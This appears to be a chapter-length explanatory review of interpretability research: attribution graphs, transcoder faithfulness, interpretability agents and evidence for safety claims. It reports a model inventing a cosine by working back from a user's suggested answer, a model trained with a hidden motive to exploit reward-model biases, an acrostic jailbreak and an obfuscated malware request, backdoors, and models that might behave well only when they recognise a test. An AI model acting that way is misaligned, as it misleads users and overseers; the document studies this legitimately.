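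The finished graph describes the corrected copy of the model. To test whether it also describes the original model, researchers change some features inside the original and check whether the effects match the arrows in the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), opens with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin.

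In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes names of capitals. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by pushing groups of features below zero in the real model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting those capital-promoting features made the model name things that aren't capitals.

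They then built a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, and took the California features from it. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California. Swapping in features for places that aren't US states also worked, but those features sometimes had to be amplified much more.

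### Other cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Several other graphs also contained intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break before the second line. Adding features for a different word at that point made the line end in that word in 70 per cent of trials on 25 poems. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the features.

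Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and the graph ran through features for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt didn't name. When the team inhibited these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses this graph as evidence that the model takes a route resembling understanding rather than a superficial one. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious, calling it a textbook case and reporting that in a similar one about heart trouble, they couldn't tell whether the model was really weighing two diagnoses.

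For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get a last digit of 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables and journal citations, wherever the next number depended on such a sum. This is rare evidence that a mechanism carries over to very different prompts.

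The model's written reasoning was misleading in another case. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine. The graph shows that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the user didn't suggest an answer, the team saw no calculation, though they couldn't rule out one that the graph missed.

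Other graphs concerned when the model declines to answer. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. Strengthening the familiar-name features made the model name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person. Recognising a name also seems to have caused a real error, in which the model credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. The circuit is probably incomplete, because the interventions had to be very strong and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

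The team also examined a version of the model with a hidden motive to exploit biases in reward models, like the one that auditors later investigated with NLAs. One feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one when the same text wasn't formatted as a conversation. Inhibiting this feature and several related ones cut the probability of one biased behaviour from about 48 to 12 per cent. The transcoder's training text included the invented documents about the biases, but the training text for the sparse autoencoder in the NLA trial did not. The team also knew the motive before they looked.

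### How much stays unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

Error nodes are one reason some traces fail. In one sample graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61 per cent of the influence on the output led back to the prompt through features alone, and the rest came from error nodes. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The team could see features for refusing, but not what had activated them.

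A faithful copy of a model should also respond to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and found that the effects one layer later were fairly similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The differences grew quickly over later layers, so long chains of features are more doubtful than single links between features.

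The interventions are also a weaker check than they appear. The standard procedure holds everything up to a chosen layer at values that follow from the graph, so features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Researchers also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

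Freezing attention can reverse the result of an intervention. In one case, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words, and the model began to give instructions before refusing at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that features for a new sentence help trigger the refusal. Inhibiting these features with attention frozen mostly made the model refuse more directly. When attention could respond, the same intervention made the model continue the instructions.

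### Adding attention to the graphs

The first graphs use the model's attention weights but don't explain them. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than the model answering "B" because the prompt contained a "B". For the Dursley example, a graph would show that "urs" came from the earlier "urs", but not the match that makes an induction head attend there.

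Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's attention score (the match between a query and a key) is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j$$

where $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the strengths and directions of the features at the position that attends, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the position it attends to. (Bias and error terms complete the sum.) The largest terms show which pairs attract attention. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

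On the question about the war, the researchers found heads that respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. These heads favour correct answers in general, and more so when the prompt calls for a choice. In the graph, these features came partly from a feature for 1945 as the end of the war. The analysis therefore covered some of the knowledge that the Chinchilla study had left aside, though in another model and on only one question.

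Self-repair made the experiments harder. The team had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to stop it from copying a name by induction. When they froze the other heads' attention, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

The new method has drawbacks. Two transcoder features can be connected through a huge number of chains of heads, so the team used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the arrows may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head attends little to the other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, dividing the query-key space into a few interpretable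 components.

### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Some of the removed steps are repeats, such as one "Copenhagen" feature activating another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted in February 2026, argues that training also pushes these transcoders to skip steps the model actually performs.

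The team built a two-layer network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

In the real network, the first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features never activated. Its first-layer features had learned a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

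Letting an active feature write to more layers usually adds less to the penalty on active features than activating a new feature at a later layer. This is because the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. For $N$ vectors of length $d$, that length is $\sqrt{N}\,d$, whereas penalising each vector separately would give $Nd$. Writing to nine layers therefore counts only three times as much as writing to one.

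*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also reports evidence from language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder gave different accounts of how the model continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and inhibiting these changed "sell" to "selling". The same features also worked on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised.

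Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the per-layer account could be the wrong one. The toy network has only 16 inputs, which makes it unusually easy to reproduce with a lookup table. One commenter objected that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The team proposed penalising each output vector separately, but another commenter had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and seen little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

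The bias removes steps from a graph but doesn't add false ones, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step in the Dallas example. That step also passed a test that replaced Texas with California. Graphs that seem to show memorisation, or no calculation at all, deserve more suspicion.

### How the model tracks the length of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model must estimate how many characters are in the current line, compare this with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. It must do this from tokens, without being given character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied this one behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and explained much more of it than a single attribution graph could.

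The team first tested for quantities they expected to find and made little progress, partly because they hadn't separated the current character count from the line width. An attribution graph that included attention then showed features for both. Some were active when the line had roughly 35 to 55 characters, others at 45 to 65, and so on. The team tested the features on ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

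Ten such features turned out to be points along one curve. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting line, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. The curve helps the model compare two numbers. If it stored counts along a straight line, a dot product would merely multiply them, and the result would keep rising with no peak where they match. On a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of counts against the other. With $c_i$ for the current count and $w_k$ for the width, the score

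$$c_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_k$$

is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

The remaining space and the length of the next word then lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The character count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length of four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.

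Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in those six dimensions with a different count, and the model changed where it broke the line. They also used the explanation to find text that misleads the model. In listings of code changes, the symbol "@@" can mark a new starting point for counting, and some counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect were mostly symbols used in code.

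The team didn't establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that span more than one token. They relied on features alone to study how the model chooses the next word. They also warn that the geometric analysis took researchers a lot of time and suits quantities they already know how to measure.

Work on open models suggests that the geometry only partly carries over. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, on tasks such as tracking indentation and bracket depth. They found the curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens, but found more complicated or incoherent patterns when the task required combining information across positions or extracting meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's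 size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks, and that automatic labels for the counting features often don't describe what those features do.

### What a single graph covers

An attribution graph gives a deeper explanation than a list of components or labels, because it shows proposed roles for features and connects them from prompt to output. But it explains only one output on one prompt. The Dallas graph doesn't show how the model answers other questions about capitals, or even the same question worded differently.

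Comparing graphs helps less than one might expect, because two graphs can look different even when the mechanism is much the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared, multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues examined 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided the idea among narrower features.

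The method can be used on a wide range of prompts because nobody has to define a task or write contrasting prompts first. Lindsey and colleagues say that with a trained transcoder, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. If failed graphs take as long as successful ones, a success rate of a quarter means four to eight hours per useful graph, before any interventions. That is far quicker than a study like the one of IOI, but too slow to cover a model's behaviour unless AI agents can read the graphs. Open tools have made the graphs easier to produce. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the public library circuit-tracer, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library that also trains the transcoders.

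Ameisen and colleagues also tried to find connections between features that hold beyond a single prompt, by calculating them from the weights alone. For two-digit addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense. Across the whole model, most were hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

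## Handing the explanation step to AI agents

After software locates a circuit, people may still need weeks of guessing and testing to work out what its parts do. Interpretability agents attempt that step. If they do it well, researchers could study hundreds of circuits as closely as the IOI team studied one. In 2026, Haklay et al. and Khan et al. built two such agents, both of which start from an already located circuit.

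### The loop and its tools

Both agents take the circuit one component at a time and imitate what a researcher does:

1. Look at the component's attention patterns or activations on prompts for the task.
2. Write down one or more guesses about what the component does.
3. Design an intervention that tests a guess, such as activation patching, and run it.
4. Keep the guess if the result fits. Otherwise revise it and test again.

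Haklay and colleagues' agent has four tools, which let it request a head's attention pattern, apply the logit lens to a component's output, patch an activation, or list a prompt's tokens and their positions. Its instructions require patching experiments and tests on prompts that the researchers didn't supply. Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), writes its own Python code using a small library. Before each test, it has to state the result it expects if its guess is right. It gets three guesses per component and five attempts to get each stage's code to run.

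HyVE did well at explaining one part of the transformer that outputs the running fraction of x's. It noticed that the first-layer MLP block's output was very different for x than for other letters, and hypothesized that the block detects x. To test this, it replaced the block's output at an x with its output for another letter, and vice versa. The transformer's final output changed almost exactly as if the letters themselves had changed.

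### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that people had already explained. Two were IOI circuits, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The other four were for the Greater-Than task, the Colored Objects task, completing three-letter acronyms, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had 8 to 64 components.

Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the researcher and made 6,382 tool calls over three runs, averaging about 14 calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. It then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each description to one in the original paper.

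For comparison, the same model wrote descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of results for 10 prompts. This baseline couldn't run its own experiments, and the contrasting prompts for patching were chosen at random. Both systems came fairly close to the human explanations but didn't consistently match them, and the agent did no better overall than the baseline.

The scoring may hide some of the agent's advantage. The judge saw only final descriptions, so a correct description scored the same whether the agent had tested it carefully or guessed. The judge also chose from a short list. For Greater-Than, the list had only two published descriptions, one for a group of MLP blocks and one for a group of heads, so knowing the component type would have been enough to pick the right one.

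The agent tested its guesses on new kinds of prompt. For head 9.9, a name-mover in the IOI circuit, it tried other verbs, sentences with three people, and companies in place of people. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which is a fair description of what happens in IOI. It also concluded, wrongly, that the head works only for human names. In the published acronym circuit, which is in the same model and was one of the six in the study, head 9.9 copies capital letters. A judge that matches descriptions to the label "name-mover" wouldn't catch this mistake.

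### Weak labels and memorised answers

The agent sometimes disagreed with the published label because the label was poor. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the head attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

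The task about boxes has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published explanation puts 40 heads in a group that supposedly attends to the right object and copies it. Over 500 examples, 28 of the 40 heads gave the right object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so only 2 per cent of the time. An agent that described such a head accurately would lose marks because its description would differ from the published one.

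Memorisation can produce the opposite error, a good score that doesn't come from the experiments. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools, it listed all the name-mover, S-inhibition and induction heads by number and described their roles. It also named two duplicate-token heads that aren't in the paper. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly didn't use the paper's terms, so its logs contained little evidence of memorisation. Claude didn't recognise the task about boxes, but it could still guess an algorithm broadly like the published one.

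To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, the team corrupted the results before returning them. If $r$ is the real result and $r'$ is the same set of numbers in random order, the agent received

$$(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,r'$$

Scores dropped sharply once the noise level $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so the experiments mattered. An agent that was only reciting the paper would have done equally well at any $\alpha$. Noise below 0.7 had little effect, which is harder to interpret. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have found the real pattern by comparing several prompts, since random errors wouldn't repeat across them.

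### Scoring without an expert's answer

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the team exchanged the matrices that determine where the heads attend ($KQ$) and, separately, the matrices that determine what they copy ($OV$). They defined the distance between the heads as

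$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each exchange moves the output probabilities. A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The usual measure of this is the silhouette score. For one head it is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the team averaged it over all the heads in a circuit:

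| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

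The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts', and the one-pass system again did about as well. Even the experts' scores are low, which suggests that heads with the same label are only loosely interchangeable. On the boxes task, the experts' groups scored 0.17 although their description fits many of the heads badly, so the heads may well belong together under a different description.

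The swap score uses only the groups, so it can't detect when an agent sorts the heads perfectly but describes every group incorrectly. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided published circuits. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Those researchers had then retrained the models so that their weights looked more like those of an ordinary model. The programs show what each of the 163 components does. The team left out two available IOI models because an agent might remember the answer.

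For each component, HyVE wrote a description and chose one of five role tags. It also had to work out what task the whole circuit performs. Two AI judges marked the descriptions as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower mark counted. These are the results as percentages:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role tag | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
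| Description score | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Right task | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without error | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the tags apply only to MLP blocks and two only to attention heads, so an agent could get 104 of the 163 right, or 64 per cent, without any experiments by always choosing the most common tag for each type. The description score better indicates whether an agent has understood a component, and no model reached 60 on it.

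One agent correctly described the other component in the running-fraction transformer, the second-layer attention head, as computing a running fraction, but wrongly wrote that it attends more to the x's. The head attends equally to every position so far, and the fraction comes from that equal weighting. One proposed test was to ablate the head, which would show that it matters but not whether it attends equally or favors the x's.

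Weak tests like this were a common cause of failure. On a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. Human raters scored GPT-5.4's plans for testing those hypotheses at 1.71 out of 2, Gemini's at 1.41 and Claude's at 1.24. But GPT-5.4 couldn't run many of its tests because nearly half its code failed, often through mistakes with array shapes or library functions. Claude's code nearly always ran. Leaving out the testing stage lowered task accuracy from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude and from 83 to 69 per cent for Gemini.

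### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. Earlier researchers had located the circuit it uses to complete sums such as "A+B+C=". Their paper appeared after the training cut-offs of the models behind HyVE, so those models were unlikely to have memorised the findings. Khan's team chose ten components and worked out reference roles for them by hand.

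Four of the ten were included as decoys. Their outputs point towards the right answer under the logit lens, but the model's performance hardly depends on them. The last MLP block has the strongest such signal of the MLP blocks tested, yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent.

Human raters marked eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong, largely because it treated the logit-lens signals as evidence that components caused the answer. Gemini had been the best of the four models at identifying tasks in the small transformers. The sample is small, with ten components from one circuit, but it shows that a good benchmark score may not carry over to a real model.

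Claude's work on head 16.1 is the best example of the loop correcting a mistake. Claude first proposed that the head is a main route for the third number, but HyVE rejected this because ablating the head didn't lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, and tested this by also removing two stronger heads. With those two removed, ablating head 16.1 caused a large drop in accuracy. HyVE's models could draw on a literature in which backup heads are well known, whereas the IOI team could not.

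HyVE cost about $1.76 per circuit with Claude on the 84 small transformers, compared with $0.40 with Gemini. Those circuits average only two components, and the prices don't include the human work of checking the results.

### Agents that read attribution graphs

Attribution graphs already show which features influence which, so an agent can follow those connections instead of starting from heads and blocks alone. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that takes a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents move through the graph from feature to feature and can alter features to test an idea. Handling a new kind of question requires only new written instructions and tools, not further training. In the reported tests, the system did at least about as well as task-specific methods that don't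 use the graph.

Another project, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, automates only the sorting of features into supernodes. It gives a language model the features' descriptions, and the model forms the groups in one pass. On prompts like the one about Dallas, the groups included the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. They also scored as well on automatic measures of interpretability as groups made by people. However, language models learn in training that Dallas is in Texas, so the model may be good at finding steps that match what it has learned. Graphs with an unexpected step would be a harder test.

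### Results with newer models

AI companies have since released stronger models than those two studies used. In September, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer agents in *SAEScientist-Bench*, though on a simpler task than explaining a circuit. Each agent had to search a dictionary of 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of symptoms. It wrote its own test sentences and had no internet access. The final score averaged three measures: how prominent the feature is on relevant text, how well it separates relevant from irrelevant text, and how strongly it steers the model towards the concept.

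The best agents, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored 65.8 and 65.4, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The best agent scored 92.9 on separating relevant from irrelevant text, against the experts' 98.9. The gap was much wider on steering, at 31.5 against 57.8. An agent can therefore find a feature that is active when a concept is present but has little influence on what the model writes.

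Some of the experiments were very good. When looking for a feature for cats, Opus 5 tested a candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it responded to the letters "cat", and rejected it. But in one search for a Portuguese feature, the same model ignored the result of its own control and submitted a feature that had been more active on the English control sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

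*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose hypotheses, another to run experiments, a third to check the conclusions, and a fourth to decide what to revise. In one test, the system received the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the paper or its code, and had to design its own experiments. Human experts rated its handling of data, design, execution and analysis at between 83 and 92 per cent, roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. On safety topics, though, it scored only 67 per cent, compared with 48 for Claude Code. The ratings measure how well the systems tested claims that other people had already made.

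Mechanist has also made its own claims, including that Pythia-1B uses different heads to state a fact and to report another person's false belief about it. Disabling one head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71 per cent. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 per cent, and accuracy on beliefs rose to 100 per cent. Many circuits found by other automatic methods fail this kind of specificity test. The result is still closer to localisation than to a full explanation, because it identifies heads that matter for each kind of question but not how they produce the answers.

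### How to judge an agent's explanation

When an agent explains an unfamiliar circuit, readers have no known correct explanation to compare it with, and a fluent explanation is easy to believe. Most useful checks need some preparation before the agent starts.

Evaluators can first check whether the agent might be recalling the answer, by asking the underlying model, without tools, what it knows about the circuit and then having it guess each component's role from the task alone. If the agent's final explanation matches those guesses, it may still be true, but its agreement with a published answer isn't evidence that the agent can investigate. Evaluators can also give the agent scrambled results in a separate run. If it still reaches the same conclusion, it isn't relying on its experiments. Newer models will have been trained on more of the literature, so a circuit that is suitable for testing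 agents one year may not be suitable the next.

It also helps to include components with known roles that are hidden from the agent. Small transformers built from programs are a convenient source, and testing the same agent on them with the same tools gives its error rate. Gemini's results on Llama are a reason to include some components from a trained model too, with decoys among them. Comparing the agent with a baseline that guesses from the component's type, or writes its answers in one pass, shows how much of the score required investigation.

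The circuit researchers want to understand has no known correct explanation, so the best substitute is to test whether the agent's explanation helps predict the circuit's behavior. Researchers can set aside some prompts and interventions that the agent never sees, then compare how accurately a second model predicts the results with and without the explanation. For head 9.9, the claim about human names implies that ablating the head won't affect acronyms, which anyone can test.

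*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind to measure how much interpretability tools help. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then guessed the rule. Another model applied the guessed rule to 90 further cases. When the Gemma models had learned to explain themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, with RelP performing best. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

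In Karvonen and colleagues' study, activation-reading tools did not improve the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, a fairly recent model. Barez and colleagues cite that work in concluding that current tools don't clearly help interpretability agents. Both experiments measure what a tool adds to prediction, so a well-tested account of a circuit might still help more. They do show why predictions made with an explanation need to be compared with predictions made without it.

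Running an agent several times on the same circuit is more informative than running it once. Khan and colleagues repeated a subset of their circuits three times, and Gemini's task accuracy hardly varied (86 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point), while the share of GPT-5.4's code that ran varied by 7 points. If a head's role differs between two runs, at least one of the explanations needs more testing. Agreement shows that the explanation is stable, but it may still be wrong, because every run has the same model's biases and may repeat the same mistake.

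Finally, someone has to read the agent's logs to check how it reached its explanation. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of their circuits without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps, and it identified the task about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it carried out a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. For each claim in an explanation, a reviewer should find the intervention that tested it, confirm that the code ran, and ask whether the result would have been different if the claim were false.

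## Supporting a safety claim with deep or broad evidence

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy needs to know more than how one circuit works. They might ask whether the model contains a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour), why it gave a user dangerous advice, whether the retraining that followed removed the cause, or whether it could contain something harmful that nobody has noticed. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be useless for another.

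### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Deep evidence alone | Broad evidence alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful mechanism is present | Can establish it, if someone knows where to look | Suggests candidates | A search finds a candidate and a close study confirms it |
| This behaviour arises for this reason | Can establish it for the inputs studied | Suggests possible causes | Also shows how often the same cause operates elsewhere |
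| A fix works for the right reason | Can show that the fix acts on the cause | Shows how behaviour changed, including side effects | The best case for relying on the fix in new situations |
| Nothing harmful is present anywhere | Covers only the mechanism studied | Makes some kinds of harm less likely | Makes them less likely still, without proof |

Researchers can show that a harmful mechanism exists by finding it once, even if they can't explain the rest of the model. A suspicious feature isn't enough, because a model needs some representation of deceit to summarise a novel about a con man. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a sparse autoencoder for that model had features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "rootkit/backdoor". These labels suggest what the model can represent, but researchers have to alter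 a feature and watch the output to find out what the model does with it.

Claims about causes also need an intervention, though a simple one is often enough. If removing a feature stops a behaviour, the feature is a cause of that behaviour on the prompts tested, even if no one can trace the steps in between. The behaviour may have a different cause on other prompts, which a broader survey can reveal.

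Claims about fixes are harder to support, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* illustrates. The paper is about a web agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that must choose its next action from a list of those the page allows. In about a third of 2,071 actions, it chose one that wasn't on the list, often trying to use a search box that the page didn't have. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could predict these mistakes fairly well before the model generated any text. Pushing the activations along the classifier's direction corrected 85 per cent of the mistakes and disrupted 7 per cent of the valid actions. If those rates held for 1,000 actions, this steering would correct 277 of 326 mistakes and disrupt 47 valid actions, a large improvement overall.

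But much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction was at least partly tied to the format. The researchers also looked for a responsible circuit, but they did not find out why their fix worked. The best combination of heads and MLP blocks they tried corrected only 8.9 per cent of the mistakes, and the part of the prompt that the model relied on varied from case to case.

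Testing many formats might be good enough for a web agent. Such testing is less reassuring when developers retrain a model to stop it from deceiving people, because the training might remove the tendency to deceive or only teach the model to behave well when it recognises a test. Both would produce the same good scores, so it matters why the scores improved.

### Enumerative safety

Behavioural tests are poorly suited to showing that a model contains nothing harmful, because testers can try a million prompts and still miss the one phrase that triggers a backdoor. Chris Olah and others at Anthropic have proposed a more ambitious approach called enumerative safety, in which researchers list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones.

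Listing a model's features is attractive because a model has far fewer features than possible inputs. If the list were complete, and the model could act only through the features on it, checking them all would support a conclusion about every input. Researchers also wouldn't have to guess the harm in advance, because the list would include dangerous features they hadn't anticipated. This is the best reason for labelling millions of features, since no study of a single behaviour offers anything comparable.

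No existing list is complete, however. Even the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, which aren't limited to a fixed dictionary, leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance in activations unexplained. This percentage may also be a poor guide to what is missing. Failing to reconstruct a backdoor that is active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to produce a feature for it, and a dictionary could explain 99.9 per cent of the variance without one.

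Harm can also come from combinations of harmless features. A coding assistant needs to be able to read configuration files and send web requests, but one that reads a file and then sends a request might leak a password. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and some harms would involve longer chains. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy is a mild real example. It seems to have come from an interaction between two ordinary groups of features, and someone reading the labels one at a time would not have flagged either group.

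Checking combinations of features means finding out how they affect one another, which is circuit analysis of the whole model. Enumerative safety would therefore need depth as well as breadth if it were carried out in full.

### A worked example: searching a million labels

Even a complete list is only as useful as its labels. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model has a million features, of which ten are dangerous. An AI labeller flags 80 per cent of the dangerous features (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. On average it will produce

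$$0.8 \times 10 = 8 \ \text{true flags} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}000 \ \text{false ones}$$

so only about one flag in 1,250 is right. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours to review them all.

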